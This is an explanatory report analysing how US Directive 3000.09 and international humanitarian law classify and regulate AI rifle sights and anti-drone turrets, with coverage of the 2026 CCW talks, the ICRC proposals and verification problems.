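The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its operators intend, or else stop or request more operator input. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and give clear feedback on the system's status. A shot-timing sight that doesn't make clear to a soldier why the rifle hasn't fired would do badly on the feedback requirement. The weapons must also go through realistic testing, whether or not the Pentagon's central test office oversees them.

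The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's Responsible AI strategy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised positions for this work by February.

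### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

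The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship or vehicle, against time-critical or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
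- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming

A saturation attack sends more targets at once than a defence can comfortably handle. A drone is materiel, and three drones arriving within ten seconds are the kind of attack these exemptions were written for. A supervised turret that protects a crewed truck from drones therefore needs no senior review.

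The exemptions fit soldiers on foot badly. A squad resting in a wood is neither an installation nor a crewed platform. If it protects itself with a turret whose shots an operator can veto, the directive, read literally, requires senior review of the turret, although the same turret on the squad's vehicle would be exempt. A lawyer could argue that a dug-in position is an installation, since the directive doesn't define the word.

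A weapon exempt from the senior review still has to meet the standard of human judgement and pass its tests and legal review. The Congressional Research Service says semi-autonomous systems must also go through the senior review, but the directive itself exempts those without an autonomous mode.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous guns that target people, but they always need the senior review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver to it.

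### Are rifles covered at all?

The directive does not apply to "unguided munitions", and an ordinary bullet is an unguided munition. On the broadest reading, this exempts every rifle and machine gun, including one on a turret that picks its own targets.

That reading is probably wrong. The same list excludes "unarmed platforms" and "systems that are not weapon systems" as separate items, so its drafters distinguished between a munition, a platform and a system. The directive does not cover the bullet, but the sight, trigger block and gun together are more than a bullet. The department's dictionary of military terms, which the directive relies on to define "weapon system", includes a weapon's related equipment in that definition.

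The directive's purpose supports the same conclusion. It is meant to reduce the chance that a weapon engages something its operators didn't intend, and a turret with ordinary ammunition can do this as easily as a missile. The exemption for local defence would also lose much of its use if the directive didn't cover guns that fire unguided rounds, because many of the weapons that protect ships and bases from sudden attacks are guns of this kind.

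The exclusion makes more sense if it is meant to leave out only ordinary bombs and shells, which have no software and do not select targets. This narrower reading also fits with the rest of the directive, which expressly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

Still, the directive never mentions rifles or gun turrets, so a manufacturer could cite the exclusion in good faith. One added sentence in the next edition would settle whether the exclusion covers these weapons.

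### Five weapons under the 2023 text

The table assumes that the narrower reading is correct.

| Weapon | Who selects the target? | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M157 aiming aid | Soldier | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| Shot-timing sight | Soldier, by locking it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Turret needing approval of each shot | Operator, by accepting the software's proposal | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
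| Turret with a veto | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Usually not, if it defends a base or vehicle against drones |
| Turret firing alone | Software | Autonomous | Yes |

The department may have classified some of these weapons differently in private. According to Human Rights Watch, a department official told civil society groups at a January 2023 briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons systems.

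The M157 is hard to call autonomous, since it only calculates an aim point and the soldier does everything else. It is less clear whether it counts as semi-autonomous. Ballistic calculation isn't among the functions the directive lists, but the list is not exhaustive. Read literally, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon would even include a rifle with iron sights, which also engages only what its user selects. The classification affects whether the directive's testing and design rules apply to the M157, but the weapon doesn't need the senior review either way.

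A shot-timing sight is clearly not autonomous under the directive, because the soldier selects the target by locking it and the directive expressly allows the weapon to time the shot. This supports Smart Shooter's claim that its SMASH sights work automatically, not autonomously. If the tracker jumps from the locked drone to another one, the rifle may engage a drone nobody selected. That would be a weapon failure resulting in an unintended engagement under the directive. It wouldn't make the sight autonomous, because the definition depends on which targets the weapon is intended to engage.

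The answer would change if the sight selected targets by itself. The directive's list includes ranking targets that are already selected, so a soldier could lock three drones and let the software decide which to shoot first. Software that ranked every drone in view and locked the most dangerous one would be selecting the target. Smart Shooter claims that its AI prioritises threats, and a reviewer would want to know which of these it means.

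### When approval counts as selection

If the turret's software proposes a drone as a target and the operator accepts it, the operator has selected the target, because the directive lists pointing out potential targets as a permitted function.

This is harder to believe of an operator who has one second per drone and accepts every proposal. Under the directive, that operator still controls the decision, because it sets no minimum time and doesn't specify what the operator must see. The better objection is that the turret may fail the separate standard of human judgement, because an operator who can't tell whose drone it is before pressing the button can exercise very little judgement.

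Read literally, the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can both apply to a turret with more than one setting. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A turret would meet both definitions if its software could fire without approval but the army ordered operators to approve every shot.

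The rules for the senior review partly close this gap by requiring review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless another exemption covers them. But the rules don't define "mode". The turret plainly has an autonomous mode if a switch on the operator's tablet turns off the approval requirement, but the turret as delivered probably doesn't have one if the same change needs new software from the factory.

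Bullfrog, the Marine Corps' new machine-gun turret, may count as autonomous, since its maker advertises that it could fire without human approval. If the Marines' version has a working autonomous mode, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't apply. The turret could still be exempt as a supervised gun that defends a crewed vehicle against drones, but not if the military also intended to use that mode against people.

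Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar case, the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but its operator reportedly has to approve each engagement. The article concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether the military chooses to let it act alone. This is a sensible account of how the directive works in practice, but it means an outsider can't classify a turret without knowing the orders its operators follow.

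Changing those orders later should bring the turret back for review. The directive requires a senior review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous, unless an exemption applies. Commanders need approval through that review before they modify or use a weapon in ways the exemptions don't cover. The rule is sound, but it depends on the military recognising a software update as a modification that makes a weapon autonomous.

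### Can the operator really stop it?

A turret that engages a target unless someone objects is clearly autonomous. It is unclear whether such a turret is properly supervised, as both exemptions for autonomous guns require.

Supervision means the operator can end an engagement in time, even after the weapon fails. The directive counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. If a turret on an uncrewed truck keeps firing after an enemy jams its link, the operator can no longer stop it, so the turret doesn't seem to qualify as supervised and would lose the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. A turret that stops firing when the link drops would qualify.

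The veto also has to work quickly. If an operator needs half a second to react to a wrong shot, a gun that fires 850 rounds per minute will have fired about seven rounds. That may be acceptable over an empty field but could easily do too much damage next to a village. The directive leaves that judgement to the people who design and approve the weapon.

A turret that nobody can stop is clearly autonomous. It needs the full senior review even if it shoots only at drones, because the exemptions for guns all require an operator who can step in. The army can still try one out without approval for fielding, which covers operational use, even of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

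### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. The update is to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive to keep it current with AI.

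The memorandum doesn't change any of the directive's definitions or mention the standard of human judgement. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A turret with a working veto could meet that definition without anyone approving its shots, though the new directive could require more.

The department may have updated the directive without publicising it, but that would be hard to keep quiet for long. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new military command for drones and robots and does not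 mention a new edition of the directive. This is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because the article is about a different order. Until a new edition appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide.

For now, there are only predictions about the update. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that it may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses and keep a person in the loop for lethal weapons. An anti-drone turret would be hard to classify under such a rule, because it is meant to shoot machines but its bullets can kill people.

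Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised Pentagon targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it. It also raises the possibility that future warfare will require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present, so the statement is compatible with the doctrine, and neither changes Directive 3000.09.

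### Proposals to change the definitions

The dispute over these terms now extends to contracts. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in "fully autonomous weapons", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be able to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. The directive counts a turret whose operator can veto its shots as autonomous, but the Congressional Research Service reserves "full autonomy" for weapons without a human on the loop, so two parties could sign a clause on "fully autonomous weapons" and disagree about whether it covers that turret.

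A Just Security article proposes keeping the basic categories but defining "specific target group" more tightly. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

A turret could face the same problem within seconds. Suppose an operator approves three approaching drones as a group, they pass behind some trees, and four drones come out. The operator's approval can't cover all four, and the software may be unable to identify the new one. A rule that approval lapses when the gun loses track of a target would solve this, but a busy operator would have to approve the same drones again.

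The article also calls for the update to cover AI "agents" that plan and carry out several steps. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and argues that software can select targets and direct force without being part of any particular drone or gun, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include such software.

This change would matter if an army connected a dozen turrets to one program that chose the targets and ordered the guns to fire. Reviewing each turret separately would miss that program. The current text may already cover it, since the exemption for defending bases mentions networked defence, but an explicit rule would remove the doubt. The change would matter less for rifles, because even if a network sent a target to a soldier's sight, the soldier would still have to lock it and hold the trigger.

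CSIS's broadest wording goes too far because it would cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that only labels radar tracks. Its narrower definition, based on whether the software can select and engage targets without an operator, is more useful.

In a 2023 analysis with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch objected more to what the directive permits than to its categories. Its main objection was that the directive prohibits no autonomous weapon outright. It also criticised the waiver, the undefined word "appropriate" and the removal of several references to human "control". It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that lack meaningful human control.

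The criticism of "appropriate" is strong because, without published examples, nobody outside the department can tell whether a one-second approval is enough. Some flexibility is still useful, since a standard can sensibly require more of a gun near a village than of one in a minefield. The review has also been hard to observe. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the directive introduced the review, that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which may help if it is made public.

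Another of the group's objections, to the new definition of an unintended engagement, is weaker. The 2012 edition defined this as force that damages people or objects the operators didn't mean to target, while the 2023 edition refers to force used *against* them. Human Rights Watch fears that harm to bystanders no longer counts, such as when a turret's stray bullets hit a house behind the drone. But the new definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so serious harm of this kind should still count.

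### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

While the directive awaited its update, Hegseth moved to speed up other reviews. He signed a memorandum about counter-drone equipment on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the department's announcement. Under the memorandum, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

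The memorandum also speeds up approval to connect equipment to military networks and to use radio frequencies, which would help a turret with a radar and a data link more than a rifle sight. A sight benefits mainly from the shared safety reviews, because one service can rely on another's review when it buys the same product.

Whether an updated weapon needs review depends on what counts as a material change. A software update that let a turret fire without approval would obviously qualify. An update to a sight's tracker is a less obvious case, though it could change which drones the sight detects and how often it jumps between them. A service in a hurry might treat the updated sight as the same configuration and skip the review.

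The memorandum also puts pressure on officials not to refuse requests. They must treat delay as a risk, and a refusal needs a signed explanation that goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Neither the announcement nor ExecutiveGov describes a similar duty to explain an approval. Delay is dangerous because drones are killing soldiers, but the memorandum also discourages reviewers from raising doubts about a turret's software.

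Hegseth then issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel for the department's drone programmes and deleted a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. The correction seems to change who handles the paperwork but not which reviews a weapon needs.

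The announcement says that the memorandum leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, including the law on protecting certain US sites from drones. It doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. It also doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure, so an autonomous turret that needed senior approval before September very probably still needs it.

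## How does international law treat them, against drones and against people?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general law of war governs all of these guns. It allows a soldier to use a computerised sight against an enemy drone or an enemy fighter, just as with an ordinary rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and restricts the others. In September 2026 states agreed on a working definition of autonomous weapons, which leaves out today's rifle sights but may cover some turrets even when a person approves every shot. In November they left open whether any new rules would be binding.

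### A missed shot over a town

Suppose a soldier in a town fires at an attacking drone 100 metres away and 50 metres up. The bullet misses, keeps climbing at about 30 degrees and comes down two or three kilometres away, still fast enough to injure someone badly.

Under international humanitarian law, the soldier's side must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

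The miss doesn't break the rule of distinction, because the soldier aimed at a military target. Firing blindly into the sky could break it, and knowingly shooting at a television crew's drone would, since a civilian drone becomes a lawful target only if someone uses it for a military purpose.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The test is what the soldier could reasonably expect beforehand, so a shot isn't unlawful just because it happens to kill a civilian.

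A rough estimate of the risk assumes that the town has 5,000 people per square kilometre, that a tenth of them are outdoors, and that each presents a quarter of a square metre to a falling bullet. The people outdoors then cover 125 square metres of each square kilometre, so each bullet has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of hitting somebody. The first two rows use the average number of rounds per hit from the hit model.

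| Weapon | Rounds fired | Chance of hitting a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rifle, aiming error of 3 milliradians | 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Shot-timing sight, error of 1 milliradian | 1.5 | About 1 in 5,300 |
| Machine-gun turret, four seconds of fire | 57 | About 1 in 140 |

A risk of 1 in 1,000 is easy to justify if the drone is about to kill several people. A turret that opened fire 20 times a day would hit someone about once a week, even though its risk each time also looks small. Lawyers usually judge proportionality one attack at a time, so they can overlook that total. The soldier also has to consider that the drone may land on a roof with its warhead intact.

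The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon and when to fire it. A soldier with time could wait until the drone is in front of open ground, or leave it to someone with a shotgun. Very little of this is feasible with three seconds to act. An army doesn't break the rule merely because it lacks better sights, but a soldier who has a better sight and enough time to use it would find it harder to defend firing eight rounds over a town without it.

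Soldiers must also stop an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A soldier using a shot-timing sight can stop by releasing the trigger. If a turret has no working veto, nobody can stop its attack, so the commander has to take every precaution before switching it on.

### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine before using it whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies to buyers as well as makers, so Britain has to review SMASH itself.

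A rifle with a shot-timing sight should pass review easily, because it fires ordinary bullets and the sight reduces the number that miss. A turret that picks its own targets is harder to review, because the reviewer needs to know how often the software mistakes something else for an enemy drone, and in what surroundings. The makers have published almost nothing about this.

Software updates complicate these reviews, as they do the Pentagon's. At a September meeting to prepare for the November conference, France and the United States listed the review of modified weapons among the issues that still needed work, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

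The duty is also uneven, because the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I. The US military still requires legal reviews under its own policy. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate told the talks that each state should conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, and that Türkiye did not accept the agreed text as a statement of law that binds everyone. States carry out their own reviews and rarely publish them, so even among members, people outside the government usually can't tell how thorough a review was.

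### Why the Red Cross wants different rules for people

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed two additions to the draft under discussion.

The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and those whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the set of characteristics, such as heat, shape or speed, that a weapon compares with what its sensors detect. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines, which also harm whoever sets them off.

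The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that machines don't understand the signals a human uses to recognize that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also expects anti-personnel weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

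The best counterexample is probably a closed border such as the one between the two Koreas, where both sides keep civilians out and anyone who approaches may be an enemy soldier. But defectors have crossed that border on foot, and a sensor that detects a walking person can't tell a defector from an infiltrator. Frightened sentries also shoot defectors, but a sentry can at least hear someone shouting that they want to surrender.

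The ICRC's second addition would limit all other autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. An object that is military only because of its current use can become civilian again before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers.

People can still die under this limit, since a tank has a crew. The ICRC argues that a tank's appearance is good evidence that it is a military target, whereas a person's appearance often is not. The case for the rule is even stronger with an armed drone, which has nobody aboard and can't surrender.

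Many of the drones that soldiers want to shoot down fit this rule badly, though. An FPV drone with a built-in warhead is military by nature. A commercial quadcopter that an army uses for scouting is military only by use, and civilians may use the same model to film weddings or search for survivors. Read strictly, the proposal would let a turret fire by itself at the FPV drone but not at the quadcopter, even though the software may be unable to tell them apart. If negotiators want to permit anti-drone turrets, they will have to decide whether a quadcopter over a battlefield counts as a military objective by nature.

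### The precedent of ship and base guns

Navies have relied on self-firing guns for decades. The American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, finds an incoming missile by radar and can shoot at it without anyone approving the shot. The US Army later used a land version to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells.

Phalanx works in conditions that make mistakes less likely. Very few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred metres per second, the crew can switch the gun off, and the sea around the ship is mostly empty. On land there are people below, so the Army's version fires rounds that self-destruct in the air if they miss, which ordinary rifle-calibre bullets do not do. Phalanx is therefore a weaker precedent for a machine-gun turret in a town than their similar purpose suggests.

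Limiting a gun to objects doesn't remove the danger either. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship USS Missouri, and some rounds hit the Missouri. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then picked a specific target, probably the propane tanks. If the drone's target profile was a gas tank, the ban on targeting people would not cover it, but the limit to military objectives by nature would.

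### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A version that Sari (2026) quotes in a legal paper on target selection specifies that the human is the one "operating the system". The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

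Shortly before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how members understood the definition. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that neither the purpose a weapon was designed for nor its main function makes a difference.

This differs from the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what the weapon is intended to engage. A SMASH rifle falls outside the international definition because it can't fire until a soldier has locked a target and pulled the trigger. A turret that could fire on its own, but whose operator approves each drone as a target, is harder to classify. Its capability puts it inside the definition, but an exclusion for targets that people have chosen may take it out. The chair's emphasis on capability favours including it. Even then, the agreed text would not ban the turret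 but only require human control and judgement over it.

The exclusion covers a specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people carrying out the attack must have determined the group, such as a particular formation, themselves. If they only name a class of targets and the weapon picks from it, the exclusion does not apply. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction.

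Several delegations had called the exclusion a loophole. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from that final session, Ireland's delegate points out that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. This objection is serious for an attack drone that searches for an hour, but matters much less for a turret that fires two seconds after approval.

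Delegates also argued over the word "lethal", which could have excluded a turret that only shoots drones. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the objections, including that the law of war doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill and that autonomous weapons also injure people and destroy objects. South Korea wanted to add a reference to lethal force, while New Zealand and others warned that this would narrow the definition. The chair's compromise kept "lethal" in the name but included any system with the necessary capability. It therefore seems to cover an anti-drone turret that selects its own targets, even if the turret never harms anyone.

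Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported text in the draft report. The final report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Weeks earlier, the ICRC had called the draft's requirements on these points essential. They could have required a turret's maker to measure how often the turret misidentifies drones and to keep records of what it shot at. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption, and Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

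### The November conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and agreed early on 21 November to two more years of work. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" in the mandate. "Negotiate" would have pointed more clearly towards a treaty.

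Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

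Published counts of the treaty's supporters vary widely because they measure different things. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, 70 of them CCW members. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 CCW members in August. Seventy is a majority of the CCW, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot force a decision.

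The positions below come from the September preparatory meeting.

| State | What it wanted next |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, since more discussion would settle nothing |
| South Africa | A clear negotiating mandate, but only within the CCW |
| Switzerland | Binding rules, possibly combined with political commitments |
| France | Possibly negotiations, but would work towards any mandate that could win consensus |
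| United Kingdom | A new mandate that keeps broad support |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| India | More time to deliberate, without stigmatising new technology |
| United States | Several years of expert work and voluntary exchanges on national practice |
| Russia | More discussion, with no new restrictions |

Russia's delegate argued that existing law already applies to these weapons and that autonomous systems could reduce harm to civilians. That argument is reasonable for the missed shot over a town, where the existing rules are usable. It is weaker for a gun that selects people. The law forbids shooting a surrendering soldier, but it doesn't specify how reliably a machine must recognise one before an army may switch it on. Austria argues that without common rules, each state will interpret the law differently. Türkiye's statement is already an example, since Türkiye accepted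 the agreed text only on the understanding that references to human control set no new legal standard.

Britain's policy falls between these camps. In 2022 its defence ministry said it opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but Britain has generally argued that existing law is sufficient. "Context-appropriate" is as vague as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive.

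Israel has taken a similar view of existing law in past sessions and has argued that precise autonomous weapons could spare civilians. It appears to have published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive, so outsiders know less about what it requires of the weapons its companies sell. Ukraine uses AI-driven turrets every day, but LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists it among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one. These positions are compatible, because a country may want both effective anti-drone guns and limits on weapons that target people.

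Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), asked states to turn the whole expert text into a binding agreement. In December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. If the CCW stays blocked, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did with landmines. Such a treaty wouldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, but it could still close export markets to their companies.

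### The same sight, pointed at a person

Smart Shooter also sells its sights for ground targets, and neither the Red Cross ban nor the international definition would cover a soldier locking one onto a person. If that person is an enemy fighter who hasn't surrendered, shooting them with the sight is as lawful as an ordinary rifle shot.

Outside combat, police and soldiers who control a crowd must follow human rights law, which allows force only when necessary and potentially deadly force only to protect life. The best-known example of Smart Shooter's equipment in such a setting is in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank where Israeli soldiers guard several settlements.

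In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had installed a remote-controlled Smart Shooter station above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron. The station could reportedly fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was examining remote-controlled use of approved means of crowd dispersal, and that this did not include live ammunition. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in the city, objected that hundreds of people pass the spot and that a failure could hurt many of them. He also said Israel was using Palestinians to test its military technology.

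Two months later, the Associated Press reported similar guns above al-Aroub, a refugee camp between Hebron and Bethlehem, where soldiers fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, told the agency that a person always decides on the target. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that soldiers at Hebron checkpoints also used a face-recognition system called Red Wolf. As far as is publicly known, the two systems are separate.

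On these accounts, neither gun was autonomous, because soldiers chose the targets and fired. Some objections don't depend on autonomy, though. A soldier in a tower or control room sees the crowd through a camera and may find it easier to fire. But an operator out of danger has less reason to panic and reach for live ammunition, and computer-aided aiming could keep sponge-tipped bullets away from people's faces, where they can blind or kill. Which effect is larger depends on the army's rules and on how often soldiers fire, and can't be settled without records of each shot and injury.

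The Red Cross also fears that anti-personnel weapons will spread from war to policing. In Hebron, the equipment was already being used for policing in 2022, with a person still in control. If an army later let such a station select people by itself, residents might not be able to tell from the street.

### Could anyone verify a drones-only limit?

Makers and armies could reassure critics by limiting a turret to drones. They could program it to fire only at small flying objects, only above the horizon, or only at things that move faster than a person can run. Such limits would make accidents less likely, but it is much harder to prove to an outsider that they are in place and will stay there.

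Inspectors can estimate the turret's error rate by testing it. If they show it 300 people in different clothes and poses and it never tries to fire, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions is below 1%. At a checkpoint that 5,000 people pass each day, with an error rate just under 1%, the turret would still try to fire on almost 50 people a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the inspectors would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

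No number of trials would reveal a hidden setting, because a turret that ignores people in every test could have a second mode that its owner switches on later. Inspectors could look for one in the source code, but in its statement to the talks Türkiye rejected any reading of the report that would require states to share source code or training data, and other arms exporters would probably object too. Even with access, inspectors would have to confirm that each gun ran the software they had read. They could compare digital fingerprints, but the owner could install different software after they left.

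A physical limit is easier to check. An engineer could fit a metal stop that keeps the barrel at least 10 degrees above horizontal, and an inspector could confirm this in a minute. But the gun then couldn't hit anything less than about 18 metres above it at a distance of 100 metres, or less than about 7 metres above it at 40 metres. FPV drones often fly lower than that, so the stop would make the gun useless against many of them. It also wouldn't protect a person on a high balcony or a hillside. Shotgun ammunition is a better compromise because it reduces the danger to people further away, though not to those nearby.

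Arms control can work without inspections of this kind. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no verification system, and armies haven't made such lasers a normal weapon. That ban was easier to accept because armies had little need for lasers that blind people permanently, whereas they badly need anti-drone guns. A rule on turrets would probably have to rely on evidence gathered after a shooting, so each gun would need to record its shots and software version in a form that nobody can alter without detection.
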